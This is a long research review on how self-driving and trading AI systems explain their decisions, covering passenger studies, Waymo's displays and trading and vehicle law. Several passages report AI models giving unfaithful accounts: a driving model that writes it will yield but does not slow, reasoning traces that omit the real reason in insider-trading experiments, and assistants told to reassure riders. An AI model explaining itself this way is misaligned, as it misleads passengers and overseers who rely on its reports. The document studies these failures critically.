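Pinocchio's checks greatly improved consistency over a reward for accurate paths alone, and increased the path error by only about 4 per cent. The improvement over the AI judge, whose method resembles part of NVIDIA's, is much smaller. The test also favours Pinocchio, because Gemini supplied the training labels and judged the final results. Some of the gain may come from learning to match Gemini's judgements.

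To see whether more consistent reasoning helps in emergencies, Foutter and colleagues used AI to add hazards such as fires, falling cyclists and wrong-way vehicles to 66 scenes. Their model recognised the hazard and responded properly in 7.6 per cent of the scenes, compared with 4.6 per cent for Alpamayo-1.5. That is about five scenes against three, so the difference, which they describe as 1.6 times better, could easily be due to chance.

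The separate figures for Alpamayo-1.5 are more informative. Its text was a suitable response to the hazard in 17 per cent of the scenes and its path in 15 per cent, but both were suitable in less than 5 per cent. In one scene it wrote that it would yield to a cyclist and then steered without slowing down. The objections to the KAIST tests do not apply to this evidence, because it does not depend on edited sentences or on where the path ended. However, the pictures were artificial and unlike anything in the model's training, so the figures may overstate how often its text and path disagree on real roads.

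Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that passing all five checks is necessary for strict faithfulness but does not prove it. A model could write a perfectly consistent account and still compute its path without using that account. Pinocchio cannot detect this because it uses only the images, the text and the path. The same limit applies to any judge that scores finished outputs, including AlpaJudge, which NVIDIA uses to grade its newer models' reasoning and to reward them in training. To find out whether a model uses its account, someone has to edit the text or the images and see what happens to the path.

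*CausalDriveBench* gives another reason for caution about these rewards. Its researchers could compare four driving models with the general-purpose models they were built on. The models whose rewards tied the reasoning to familiar driving paths lost the most accuracy on causal questions, while a model whose reward graded its answers separately lost only about 2 points. Four models are too few to establish a rule, but the results suggest that a company should test whether training for agreement has made its model worse at recognising causes.

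NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) describes Alpamayo 2 Edge, the newest version for use inside cars, which writes its reasoning only when needed to save computing time. This is sensible, because a car has limited computing power and most driving is uneventful. But a crash can begin with a hazard that the model failed to detect, and if the model treats the scene as routine, it may write no reasoning to test. Investigators would then have to rely on the images, the planned paths and the commands, as they did in Tempe.

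## What passengers are told, and what it does for them

An engineer can compare a driving model's written reason with the log after a trip. A passenger gets a reason during the trip and has no log to check it against. In a robotaxi the passenger can't take over the driving either, so an explanation has to help with something else:

- staying calm when the car does something unexpected
- preparing, for example by holding on before the car brakes or getting ready to walk from a different drop-off point
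- asking the car to stop, or calling the company's staff
- deciding whether to take the same kind of ride again

A soothing message can calm a passenger even if it is false, but it has to be true to serve the other purposes. For example, a passenger who wrongly believes that the car has detected a stopped lorry ahead will not ask the car to stop.

### Naming the action or giving the reason

A "what" message names the action, such as "the car is braking", and a "why" message gives the reason, such as "a cyclist is ahead". Passengers can feel a car braking, so a "what" message adds little unless it comes before the braking.

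*Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2014) reports an early experiment at Stanford University that compared the two kinds of message. It calls "what" messages "how" messages. Sixty-four students drove a 12-kilometre course in a simulator, and the car braked by itself when debris or a jaywalker appeared. About a second before it braked, one group heard "Car is braking", another heard "Obstacle ahead", a third heard both, and a fourth heard nothing.

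Students who heard a reason rated the car higher for qualities such as intelligence and reliability, by a little more than half a standard deviation. Those who heard only "Car is braking" ran over the edge of the road 2.8 times on average, compared with 1.1 times for those who heard both the message and the reason. Koo and colleagues think that hearing only what the car was doing made drivers passive. But running over the road edge was the only one of six driving measures that differed. The preference for reasons is more relevant to robotaxis, because their passengers don't steer.

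Koo and colleagues also concluded that the combined message made drivers feel worst, perhaps because it was too much to take in. That result is doubtful because they describe a scale on which higher scores mean better feelings, yet the group they reported as feeling worst scored 15.6 and the group they reported as feeling best scored 11.8.

### Before or after the car acts

In *Look Who's Talking Now*, 32 people rode in a simulated car that drove itself. Each took four drives of six to eight minutes, with three unexpected events per drive. On one drive the car gave no explanations. On each of the other three, it either explained itself seven seconds before acting, did so within a second after acting, or announced its plan and then asked for permission.

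People trusted the car most when it explained its actions before taking them. Explanations given afterwards raised trust no more than giving none. The differences between the four drives accounted for about 13 per cent of the variation in trust ratings, after allowing for some people being more trusting than others. Neither anxiety nor mental effort differed measurably between the drives. Asking for permission did not help much, and people rated the car that asked as less intelligent than the one that announced its plan.

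The events also differed between the drives, which weakens the comparison. The car slowed down, stopped or changed its route when the explanation came first, but changed lanes twice and rerouted once when it came afterwards. Passengers may find a sudden lane change more worrying than a gradual stop, regardless of when the explanation comes.

A car can give seven seconds' warning only of events it can predict that far ahead. Uber's car in Tempe recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, too late for a spoken warning to help. A robotaxi can announce a detour or a blocked drop-off point in advance, but it will usually have to explain an emergency stop afterwards.

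### When the explanation is wrong

*What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when a car drives well but explains itself badly. In the online study, 232 people watched videos of simulated drives, each 10 to 30 seconds long. Each participant saw nine scenes three times, with identical driving but a different explanation each time. When the car slowed for a pedestrian, for example, the correct version was "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." A second version replaced the pedestrian with a cyclist, so only the reason was wrong. In the third, the car also announced that it was merging right.

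The table gives average ratings from 0 to 10, except in the second row, which gives the share of answers in which people preferred to rely on the car instead of driving themselves:

| | Correct | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort in relying on the car | 4.6 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| Would rely on the car | 37% | 24% | 16% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.4 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
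| Confidence in the car's driving | 5.2 | 3.7 | 2.8 |

Confidence in the driving fell by almost half between the first column and the last, although the driving was the same. It fell about 0.45 points further if the action the car wrongly announced would have caused a crash.

Kaufman and colleagues found this surprising, but the participants may have been reasoning well. A car that announces a cyclist when a pedestrian is crossing may have mislabelled the pedestrian, and wrong labels contributed to the death in Tempe. If a separate program wrote the message, the mistake would not be evidence of how well the car drives, but the participants could not tell whether that was the case. Kaufman and colleagues suggest that a display could reassure riders that the car drives well even when its explanation is wrong, but they acknowledge that this could mislead people if the same software drives the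 car and writes the explanation.

The experiment had no version without explanations, so it measures the harm from wrong explanations but not the benefit of correct ones. It also probably overstates the harm. Two-thirds of the explanations were wrong, and seeing each scene three times made the errors hard to miss. A passenger looking at a phone might never notice that an explanation called a pedestrian a cyclist. Passengers are even less likely to notice a false reason that fits the scene, and current driving models can write such reasons.

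### What people ask

In *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, Molaei, Robert and Banovic (2025) showed 17 people six half-minute videos each, two uneventful, two with a near-crash and two with a crash. The videos came from cars with human drivers, but the researchers presented them as recordings from a self-driving car. Participants then typed their own questions to the car, and a hidden researcher posing as the car answered.

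They asked more than 300 questions, which fell into five groups:

- **Recovering from an incident (24 per cent):** "Was anyone hurt?"
- **What the car can do and how it works (23 per cent):** "How often can you detect road signs?"
- **Checking their own idea of what happened (19 per cent):** "Did the rain affect your braking ability?"
- **Challenging a decision (19 per cent):** "Why did you advance when there was a car in front of us?"
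- **The car's situation and condition (16 per cent):** "Are your sensors working?"

A one-line reason for the last manoeuvre would leave most of these questions unanswered. Many were about what would happen next, and some were really requests, such as asking the car to pull over. People had few or no questions about the uneventful drives.

In a second experiment, Molaei and colleagues tested whether explanations improved understanding. They showed 83 people videos of crashes and near-crashes, then quizzed them on what had happened. The median score was 57 per cent for people who only watched the videos, 58 for those who could also question a language model, and 65 for those who also read an account of what happened. People who had both the account and the language model scored 65 as well.

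Being able to ask questions was not enough, apparently because people did not know what to ask. In the group that had only the question-and-answer program, 42 per cent of questions were about the scene. The program, which used an early OpenAI model, answered these questions correctly about 95 per cent of the time. On general questions about self-driving cars, it was right 61 per cent of the time in that group and 48 per cent in the group that also read the account. Current models would probably do better, but a passenger would still find it hard to tell which answers to believe.

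The result favours a car that gives a short account unprompted and lets passengers ask for more. However, the account contained much of the information that the quiz tested, so part of the improvement may just be people remembering what they had read.

### When to speak and when to stay silent

Passengers would soon tire of a car that announced every pedestrian and every change of speed. *When2Talk* (Hamid, Li and Liang, 2026) studied 41 people aged 19 to 30 who wore virtual-reality headsets and sat in the passenger seat of a simulated car. They sometimes watched the road and sometimes used a phone. On one set of rides, a recorded voice described each event immediately. On the other, it spoke immediately, waited about 20 seconds or stayed silent, following a plan that the researchers had fixed for each situation.

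The selective voice was much less of an interruption, scoring 2.1 out of 7 compared with 3.7. People also rated its choices as more appropriate, at 5.1 compared with 4.5. Trust was the same, but people found the selective voice less useful, at 3.7 compared with 4.5.

The loss of usefulness came from the messages the voice left out. When it delayed the news that the drop-off point was blocked or that the trip would take longer, people found the message about as useful as before and the timing better. But when it said nothing about a pedestrian they could see crossing, they missed a message they had wanted. One participant valued a message about an emergency vehicle because it "confirms that the car noticed the event too." Participants who initially trusted self-driving cars less were more likely to prefer the voice that always spoke. Hamid and colleagues suggest briefly acknowledging important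 events and leaving any detail for later.

Small differences in these ratings may not mean much. For the emergency vehicle, both voices gave the same message at the same moment, yet people rated the selective one as slightly more of an interruption (2.5 compared with 1.9). The drop in interruption ratings for the other events was much larger, at about 1.5 to 2.3 points.

*An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (Braoui, Bouali and Farhi, 2026) proposes explaining a car's action only when it conflicts with the passenger's request. The passenger asks the car to drive faster, drive more carefully or stop. One language model turns the request into a command, and a driving policy trained by reinforcement learning sets the speed. A second language model checks whether the car's action conflicts with the request. If it does, a third writes a short explanation,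 for example that the car is slowing down for a traffic light although the passenger is in a hurry.

This rule is sensible, since a passenger who asked for speed and feels the car slowing will naturally wonder why it is slowing down instead of going faster. But it would leave out the hazards that passengers most want the car to acknowledge. If no passenger's request conflicts with stopping for an ambulance, the car would stop without explaining why.

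No passengers have tried the system. Braoui and colleagues tested it in simulation and themselves judged the explanations. In one of their examples, the explanation is that the car accelerates "to smoothly merge with traffic ahead", but the road has a single lane in each direction and the simulation allowed no sideways movement. The third model receives the request, the action and a summary of the surroundings, but not the calculation behind the action, so the reason it gives is a guess. Its instructions also require it to be reassuring.

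The first model interpreted 32 of 33 test requests correctly. It mistook the other, a request to stop, for a request for a more comfortable ride. The system asks the passenger to confirm its interpretation before acting, so the passenger could correct this mistake, but waiting for confirmation would also delay an urgent stop. A car should probably begin to slow down as soon as it detects a possible request to stop, and ask for confirmation afterwards.

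### More trust or better judgement?

Most of these experiments measured whether people trusted or liked the car. Trust is warranted only if it matches how well the car drives. Suppose passengers rate their trust in a safe car and a faulty one at 5 out of 7. An explanation that raises both ratings to 6 has increased trust without improving anyone's judgement. If the explanation instead raises the safe car's rating to 6 and lowers the faulty car's to 3, it has helped passengers tell the two apart.

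None of these experiments tested for that. In *Look Who's Talking Now*, the car always acted reasonably, so the higher trust may have been deserved, but the same announcements might have raised trust in a dangerous car just as much. Kaufman and colleagues dropped three scenes from their analysis because the simulated car had broken the speed limit, crossed the centre line or failed to yield properly. Those scenes could have given a first hint of whether a correct explanation helps people notice bad driving or makes them excuse it.

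Molaei and colleagues tested participants' knowledge instead of their opinions, including what they knew about the abilities of self-driving cars. With the written account and answers to questions combined, the median score on that test rose only from 64 to 68, a difference that could be due to chance. Every participant wrongly answered that self-driving cars cannot recognise a vehicle stopped in front of them. The mistake is understandable, because they had just watched six crashes and near-crashes that they believed involved a self-driving car, but no form of explanation corrected it.

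There is some evidence that other information can help. *Look Who's Talking Now* cites two experiments from 2013 in which drivers understood the automation's limits better if they could see how uncertain it was. A passenger might likewise learn more from a message that heavy rain is impairing the car's sensors than from a reason for each manoeuvre. But those experiments involved drivers, and passengers may respond differently because they cannot take over.

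Simulators and videos also leave out much of what makes a ride frightening, such as the risk of injury and the lurch of the seat when the car brakes. Most of the experiments used young people, often students, in sessions of about an hour or less, so they cannot show whether passengers still listen to explanations after many rides. They also asked for ratings and did not record whether passengers asked a car to stop when they had good reason to. This research can be done on real roads. Hamid and colleagues cite an on-road evaluation by Kim and others, which found that the timing of explanations changed how people rated automated driving. This finding is also about ratings, which may not reflect how well the car drives.

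### What Waymo shows its riders

Robotaxis mostly show passengers a picture instead of giving spoken reasons. In a presentation, Waymo (2024) invites riders to check the passenger screen to see what its driving system detects and the route it is taking. A Tech Brew reporter (2023) described an animated map showing parked vehicles, people on the pavement and traffic lights.

The map is mainly a "what" message. If the car stops and the map shows a person in front of it, the rider can work out a likely reason. The map can also give the confirmation that some of Hamid and colleagues' participants wanted. But a car can detect an object correctly and still make a bad decision. Cruise's robotaxi had correctly labelled and tracked the woman it later ran over, and at least one Waymo car stopped for a school bus and then drove past its stop arms.

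Waymo designed the display partly to build trust. According to an older Google Design article, the car collects far more data than a rider would want to see, so the company turns it into "tidy visuals" that reassure passengers "that the car is making safe, sound decisions". Leaving out most of the data is reasonable, but a display that hides the car's uncertainty to reassure passengers can make them trust the car more than they should.

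In August 2026 Waymo added Google's Gemini, a conversational assistant, to its newer Ojai vehicles. Riders can use it to set the temperature or ask about a monument. Waymo (2026) also lists "journey information" and "Waymo education" among its uses, but the published examples do not include asking why the car just braked. According to Google's *Waymo is bringing Gemini into its custom Ojai vehicles* (2026), the assistant runs independently of the driving system and stays inactive until the rider engages it. Unless the assistant receives data from the driving system, its answers about a particular manoeuvre would be guesses.

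*Waymo to add Gemini AI assistant to robotaxi* (Leggett, 2026) reports that the assistant does let a rider ask the car to pull over by voice. It has no other control over the car's movement or route. Wong found the instructions for an unreleased version in Waymo's app and reports that they included reassuring riders. The released version may have different instructions, but an assistant that reassures riders without information about what the car is doing could discourage them from making a justified request to stop.

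The new screens also have a Calm Mode, which dims the display and shows very little about the trip, according to Just Auto. Riders who trust the car can therefore choose to see less, as some of Hamid and colleagues' participants wanted.

When something goes wrong, people take over much of the explaining. Waymo's help page on interrupted trips tells riders that the car may pull over, or stop in the road if that is safest, and that they should stay inside with their seat belts on and contact support. After a collision, support staff call the rider through the car's speakers or by phone. If the car cannot continue, Waymo promises that a roadside team will arrive within a few minutes and that the rider's screen will show details of the team member. Riders can therefore get answers to several of the questions that Molaei and colleagues collected, such as whether the ride can continue and who is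 coming to help, before anyone knows why the car stopped.

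## What the law requires to be explained

A robotaxi company can mostly choose what to tell its passengers, but it has less choice when a court, a regulator or an injured person has a legal right to information. The laws on trading and driving mainly give these parties access to tests, records and descriptions of a system. Few entitle anyone to the reason for a particular trading order or steering decision, and the clearest legal rights to an explanation mostly do not cover trading or driving.

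### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market price

The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) concerns 13 cryptocurrency trades that no person approved. Quoine ran an exchange and also did about 98 per cent of its market-making, which means posting offers to buy and sell so that customers always have someone to trade with. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to make the matching changes to the program that posted its offers. The program could no longer fetch prices from other exchanges and stopped posting. Over the next six days, the exchange's list of waiting orders shrank.

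Two customers had borrowed ether, a cryptocurrency, from Quoine. The exchange's software used the few remaining orders to estimate the cost of closing their positions, and calculated that they might not be able to repay. The software then automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.

That price came from a trading firm called B2C2. Its program normally calculated prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange, and it needed a starting price to run. So Maxime Boonen, one of B2C2's directors, had given it a fallback of 10 bitcoin per ether for times when there were too few orders. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin. B2C2 sold about 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin, when they were worth about 12 bitcoin.

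Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. B2C2 sued, because Quoine's own terms described a filled order as irreversible.

Both sides agreed that the algorithms had worked as their programmers intended. That was a complete causal explanation, but it did not decide the case. Quoine argued that the customers had bought by mistake. In Singapore, a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side actually knew of the mistake. A court can also set a contract aside if the other side ought to have known and behaved unconscionably. Nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades as they happened, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge counted.

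### The majority looked to the programmer

Four of the five judges held that Quoine had broken its contract. B2C2's program was deterministic, which the majority defined as always producing the same output from the same input, and it could do only what its programmer had set it to do. The majority therefore worked backwards from its output to the programmer's state of mind.

The trial judge had considered what Boonen knew when he wrote the relevant code. The majority also considered what he knew up to the moment of the trade, because a programmer, or whoever runs the program, might learn of a mistake later and leave the program running to profit from it. They asked whether Boonen knew, or ought to have known, that only a mistaken buyer would ever accept his price, and whether he was acting to take advantage of that. They did not expect anyone to foresee the exact mistake.

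They concluded that he was not. Boonen first set the fallback at a very high number, then cut it to 50 bitcoin and finally to 10. The trial judge accepted that he mainly wanted to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. Boonen knew that the list of orders might run empty, but he had not thought about customers who traded with borrowed money, and there was no evidence that he knew of Quoine's fault before the trades. He would have had to foresee "a perfect storm of events" to know of the mistake.

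The majority also held that the customers had made the wrong kind of mistake, because their assumption that the exchange would work properly was about the circumstances of the contract, not its terms.

Quoine had instead suggested imagining the two sides meeting on a trading floor just before the deal and asking what they would have known and agreed. The majority called this artificial. Both sides had chosen to trade through algorithms and had not bargained for a right to review the results.

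### The dissent looked at the trade itself

Jonathan Mance, the fifth judge, would have let Quoine cancel the trades. He agreed that the contracts were not void, but thought a court could set them aside as a matter of fairness. He asked what any reasonable trader would have thought after learning of the trades and the state of the market.

At 6.15 the next morning, Boonen sent Quoine an e-mail headed "Major Quoine database breakdown". He testified that he had briefly wondered whether something incredible had happened in the market. But B2C2 was connected to 15 exchanges, and Mance thought these would have ruled that out within a second. The majority gave the e-mail little weight because Boonen wrote it after the trades. They added that someone who had planned to exploit such a fault would hardly have reported it.

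Mance objected that the majority's test was almost impossible to meet. Boonen would have had to predict these particular trades, or believe that every trade at his price, in any market, must be a mistake. If a human trader were offered 250 times the going rate, a court would judge the trader by what was obvious at the time, and Mance saw no reason to apply a different standard when computers made the deal.

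The majority's approach gives more certainty to someone who has just made a trade, while Mance's avoids a windfall worth millions of dollars. The two approaches also call for different explanations, because the majority needed to know why a programmer had chosen a number, whereas Mance needed only the price, the market conditions and the reaction of someone who understood both.

### Would the programmer test work for a system that learns?

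The majority's reasoning depends on the program being deterministic, and the judges assumed that a deterministic program cannot respond in ways that nobody programmed. But a neural network whose training has finished can be deterministic in the sense that it gives the same output for the same input every time, and still respond in ways that nobody programmed.

Suppose that B2C2 had trained an agent by reinforcement learning in a simulated market, and the agent had learned to ask for 10 bitcoin when the list of orders was nearly empty because doing so occasionally earned an enormous profit. It would behave much as Boonen's program did. But the engineer who trained it would have chosen only the reward and the training data, so she could not tell a court why the price was 10. Under the majority's test, B2C2 would probably keep the money, even if every such profit in training came from somebody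 else's error. The price-trigger strategy that Dou and colleagues' simulated traders learned raises the same difficulty, since no programmer had it in mind.

Extending the period for assessing knowledge up to the trade helps a little. If B2C2's staff studied the agent, learned that it profited from breakdowns and left it running, they would have the knowledge that Boonen lacked. A policy explanation could then count against the firm that commissioned it, which gives firms a reason not to commission one. The Singapore Court of Appeal treats deliberately ignoring the obvious as knowledge, but a firm that never examines a complicated network may not be ignoring anything obvious.

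Mance's test fits a learned system better because it does not depend on anyone's reasons for writing the code. But it is harder to apply when a price is less absurd than 250 times the market rate, as most are. If a trade went through at twice the market rate while the market was falling, reasonable traders might disagree about whether something had malfunctioned, and nobody would know for months whether the trade would stand.

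A language model that trades might write, just before selling, that the buyer must be making an error. The judges did not have to consider whether such a sentence would count as the firm's knowledge. A trace that mentioned no error would be weak evidence of innocence, because the models in the insider-trading experiments often left out the real reason. The trial judge expected the law to develop, particularly for a computer that could be said "to have a mind of its own".

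### What EU trading firms must test and record

Boonen could explain a choice he had made well before the trades. The EU requires trading firms to keep some of the records needed for such an explanation. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), a firm must record when it made each material change to its trading software, who made it, who approved it and what kind of change it was, but not why it was made. In *Quoine*, such a record would have shown that the fallback price fell from 50 to 10, but the case depended on why Boonen had chosen that price. A firm that wants to defend its algorithm in court should also record the reason for each change.

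The other duties follow an algorithm through its life:

- **Before use.** The firm must test that the algorithm does not behave in unintended ways and keeps working in a stressed market. It has to run these tests away from its live systems. A person chosen by senior management must approve the launch, and the firm must set limits on the number, price and value of orders.
- **During trading.** The firm must be able to cancel all its unfilled orders at once, and to identify which algorithm sent each one. Alerts about unexpected trading must appear within five seconds. If a strategy repeats itself more than a set number of times, the system must switch itself off until a designated member of staff turns it back on.
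- **Afterwards.** The firm's surveillance system must be able to replay its orders and trades. The firm must also compare its own logs with the records of exchanges and brokers.
- **Every year.** The risk management staff must assess the algorithms and controls and write a validation report, which senior management has to approve. The firm must also test whether its systems can handle twice the highest volumes of the past six months.

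Like the US Market Access Rule, these duties mostly concern controls around an algorithm. *Authorisation and Operating Conditions for Investment Firms*, part of the EU's main directive on financial markets, also lets regulators require a firm to describe its trading strategies, limits and controls. This description is a policy explanation, but the firm writes it itself.

The EU counts some programs that only recommend orders as algorithmic trading. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), guidance from the EU's financial markets regulator, excludes programs that only alert a trader to an opportunity, as long as no algorithm then carries out the trade. But if a program sets the price, size or timing of an order, the firm is trading algorithmically even if a trader must approve the order first. This is sensible, because human reviewers often approve recommendations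 without scrutinizing them. The European Commission does exempt algorithms from the testing rules if they only decide what to buy or sell and people carry out the orders by hand.

ESMA published the guidance in February 2026, partly in response to a 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets. The guidance does not bind firms or national regulators (ESMA, 2026). Some of its advice would have helped Knight Capital, such as applying size limits to a customer's whole order as well as to the smaller orders a firm splits it into.

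ESMA lists retraining a machine-learning component among the changes after which a firm should consider testing its algorithm again. It also warns that many small adjustments can add up to a large, untested change. The guidance gives no figure for how much change makes a new algorithm, so a firm whose agent keeps learning while it trades would have to decide that itself.

The guidance also states that trading algorithms should be explainable and that a firm must be able to explain how AI affects the algorithms' decisions. ESMA bases this on an existing rule that compliance staff must have at least a general understanding of how the firm's algorithms work. A firm could probably meet this low standard with a summary such as "the agent buys when waiting buyers outnumber sellers", even if the agent did not rely on that in a given trade. ESMA sets no test for whether the explanation is faithful.

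### India's treatment of hidden logic

India's market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), legally classifies algorithms by whether their logic is visible. Its February 2025 framework covers algorithms that ordinary investors use through their brokers, and took full effect in April 2026.

SEBI calls an algorithm "white box" if its logic is disclosed and users can replicate it, as with a program that splits a large order into equal parts over an hour. An algorithm is "black box" if users do not know its logic and cannot replicate it. Anyone who provides a black-box algorithm must register with SEBI as a research analyst and keep a detailed research report on the algorithm. If the logic changes, the provider must register the algorithm again with a new report. Exchanges must approve both kinds of algorithm and tag their orders with an identifier, so that the exchanges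 can trace the orders and switch off a faulty algorithm.

SEBI's distinction between white-box and black-box algorithms depends on what the user knows, not on how hard the algorithm is to understand. A one-sentence rule is a black box if it is kept secret. A large neural network might arguably be a white box if its provider published all its parameters, although no investor could learn much from reading them. The categories therefore address secrecy better than the complexity of learned models.

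The research report also explains a strategy in advance, not individual trades, so an investor who loses money has no right under the framework to learn why the algorithm made a particular purchase. Still, tying the report to each change of logic is useful. A provider that retrains a model every week would have to write a new report each time or argue that retraining leaves the logic the same.

### Automated vehicles in Britain

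Road law has had a more basic problem because it assumed a driver. Chesterman points to the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which requires every moving vehicle to have one. An amendment in force since 2022 treats an approved automated driving system as meeting that requirement. But the system cannot be questioned after a crash as a driver can, so lawmakers have had to decide who answers instead.

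Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires each self-driving vehicle to have an authorised self-driving entity, usually the manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for how the vehicle drives itself. A person in the driving seat is generally not liable for driving offences while the system is in control. Regulators can require companies to collect and share information, and can demand further information when they investigate a possible breach.

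It is a crime for these companies to withhold safety information or to give safety information that is false or misleading, and the penalties are heavier if someone then dies or is seriously injured. Senior managers can also be liable, whereas the fines Cruise paid in the United States fell on the company.

The Act also provides for inspectors to investigate incidents involving automated vehicles. They can demand records and examine evidence, and their purpose is to understand and reduce risks, not to establish blame. The NTSB works in a similar way, and its report on the Tempe crash identified faults in Uber's planning that might never have come out in a trial of the safety driver. People are more likely to speak openly to an investigator who isn't building a case against them, but an injured person who needs to establish who was at fault must do so by other means.

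Much of this depends on detailed regulations that the government has aimed to complete in 2027. Until they exist, it is unclear whether companies will have to keep the labels and predicted paths that mattered in Tempe, or only a summary of events.

### The UN's record of who was driving

Many countries outside the United States base their vehicle rules on United Nations regulations. UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane and drive it on motorways. It requires a data storage system for automated driving, which records the times of events such as the system switching on or off, requests for the driver to take over, and the start of emergency manoeuvres. A separate event data recorder stores measurements such as speed and braking from the seconds around a crash.

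The storage system was designed mainly to show whether the person or the car was in control, which is information needed to decide whether to prosecute a driver. When a robotaxi has nobody at the wheel, it is already known that the car was in control. The required entries could show that the car began emergency braking, but not that it had repeatedly treated a pedestrian as a new object over the previous five seconds.

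In January 2026 a UN working party approved the text of a broader regulation covering all kinds of automated driving systems. It requires manufacturers to provide a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for its intended use. Manufacturers must also monitor their vehicles on the road and report on them. A safety case is closer to a policy explanation than a list of time-stamps is, and regulators receive it before anyone has been hurt.

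### NHTSA's audit of the Cybercab

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The federal government does not approve a new model before it goes on sale, so the manufacturer has to provide an explanation only if the regulator asks for one.

On 3 September 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla to explain its declaration that the Cybercab meets all applicable federal safety standards. Tesla began commercial service with a small number of Cybercabs in Austin the same day. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) opens an audit covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles, which have no steering wheel, pedals or conventional mirrors. The regulator wants to examine the process and technical data behind the declaration, and how far the declaration depends on Tesla's view that some of the standards do not apply to such a vehicle.

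Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox, whose vehicle also lacks a steering wheel, instead asked NHTSA for an exemption and received approval in July for limited commercial use, according to Stan (2026) in *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*. Stan also notes that self-certification, which Tesla used, is the normal route, and that NHTSA was already proposing to drop the brake-pedal requirement for vehicles that only drive themselves. So Tesla may turn out to have mainly acted too early. NHTSA is using the audit to ask Tesla for its reasons, and opening it does not mean the agency has found a violation.

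These standards mostly cover a vehicle's equipment and how it protects people in a crash, so Tesla could justify every part of its certification without explaining how a Cybercab decides when to brake. NHTSA can ask about driving in other ways. For example, it sent Waymo detailed questions about school buses, but only after Waymo's cars had begun passing the buses.

### When nobody made the decision: the GDPR

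The trading and vehicle rules mostly give information to regulators, while the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives rights to the person a decision affects. Its Article 22 safeguards apply when a decision is based solely on automated processing, with no human decision-maker, and has legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Where the law allows such a decision, the person can usually ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the result. Other articles entitle them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

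Scholars long disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, because the word "explanation" appears only in an introductory recital. *Legal and Technical Feasibility of the GDPR's Quest for Explanation* (Brkan and Bonnet, 2020) argued that the provisions, read together, do create such a right, since people cannot effectively contest a decision they do not understand.

On 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the EU's Court of Justice largely settled what companies must explain about automated decisions based on personal data. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment found the customer's credit too poor. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the personal data to reach the result. A company might meet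 this duty by showing how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. It cannot meet the duty by handing over a complex formula, or by describing every step in such detail that nobody can follow it. If the company objects that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation.

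Because of the word "actually", the judgment comes closer to requiring a faithful explanation than anything in the trading or vehicle rules.

A company cannot always avoid the rules on automated decisions by having a person act on the algorithm's output. In December 2023, in an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A recommendation can therefore count as a decision if the person who receives it nearly always follows it.

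### Does the GDPR reach a trade or a braking command?

These rights seldom help someone harmed by a trading algorithm or a self-driving car, because they apply only to decisions based on personal data. An order on an exchange usually involves no personal data, and the firm on the other side of a bad trade doesn't have these rights because it isn't an individual.

One of the two customers subject to forced purchases in *Quoine* was an individual, Yu Tomita, and the exchange's software acted on the state of his account without contacting him. If a broker did that to a customer in the EU today, the customer could fairly argue that it was an automated decision with a significant effect. The broker might then have to explain why it closed the position, though nobody would have to explain B2C2's price.

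Brkan and Bonnet imagine a self-driving car that uses only information about the weather, the road, its tyres and the distance to other vehicles. It miscalculates its braking distance on ice, and a passenger is badly injured. The decision significantly affects the passenger, but the car used no personal data, so the passenger has no right to an explanation under the GDPR. Brkan and Bonnet argue that lawmakers should extend the right to anyone whom an algorithm's decision seriously affects, whatever data it used.

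Real robotaxis are a less clear case because their cameras film people. Brkan and Bonnet note that if personal and other data cannot be separated, the GDPR's safeguards apply to all of it. A pedestrian filmed by a car before it hit her might therefore get past the first obstacle. She would still have to persuade a court that braking too late was a "decision" about her under Article 22, which lawmakers wrote with matters such as loans and job applications in mind. She would probably fail, and even if she succeeded, the case could take years, too long for the right to be much use to her while she was in hospital.

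### The AI Act's right to explanation

The EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation that does not depend on personal data. Article 86 covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that a person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements.

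This right applies only to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, credit scoring and access to public benefits, so it does not cover trading or driving. ESMA confirms that AI-based algorithmic trading is not currently a high-risk use, though the list is reviewed annually.

Annex III lists safety components used in managing road traffic, but Article 86 expressly excludes that category. Self-driving software in a car falls under the EU's separate vehicle approval system, and most of the AI Act does not apply to it directly. The amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 and EU lawmakers negotiated in 2026 aimed to postpone the main duties for Annex III systems to December 2027, but did not add trading or driving to the annex.

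The wording of Article 86 also suits systems that advise. It refers to a decision that an organisation takes "on the basis of the output" of an AI system, as when a bank refuses a loan after reading a score. When a self-driving vehicle brakes, no separate decision comes between the system's output and its effect. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 can apply when a person made the final choice. This closes a gap for people affected by a system's advice, but not for those affected by actions a system takes itself.

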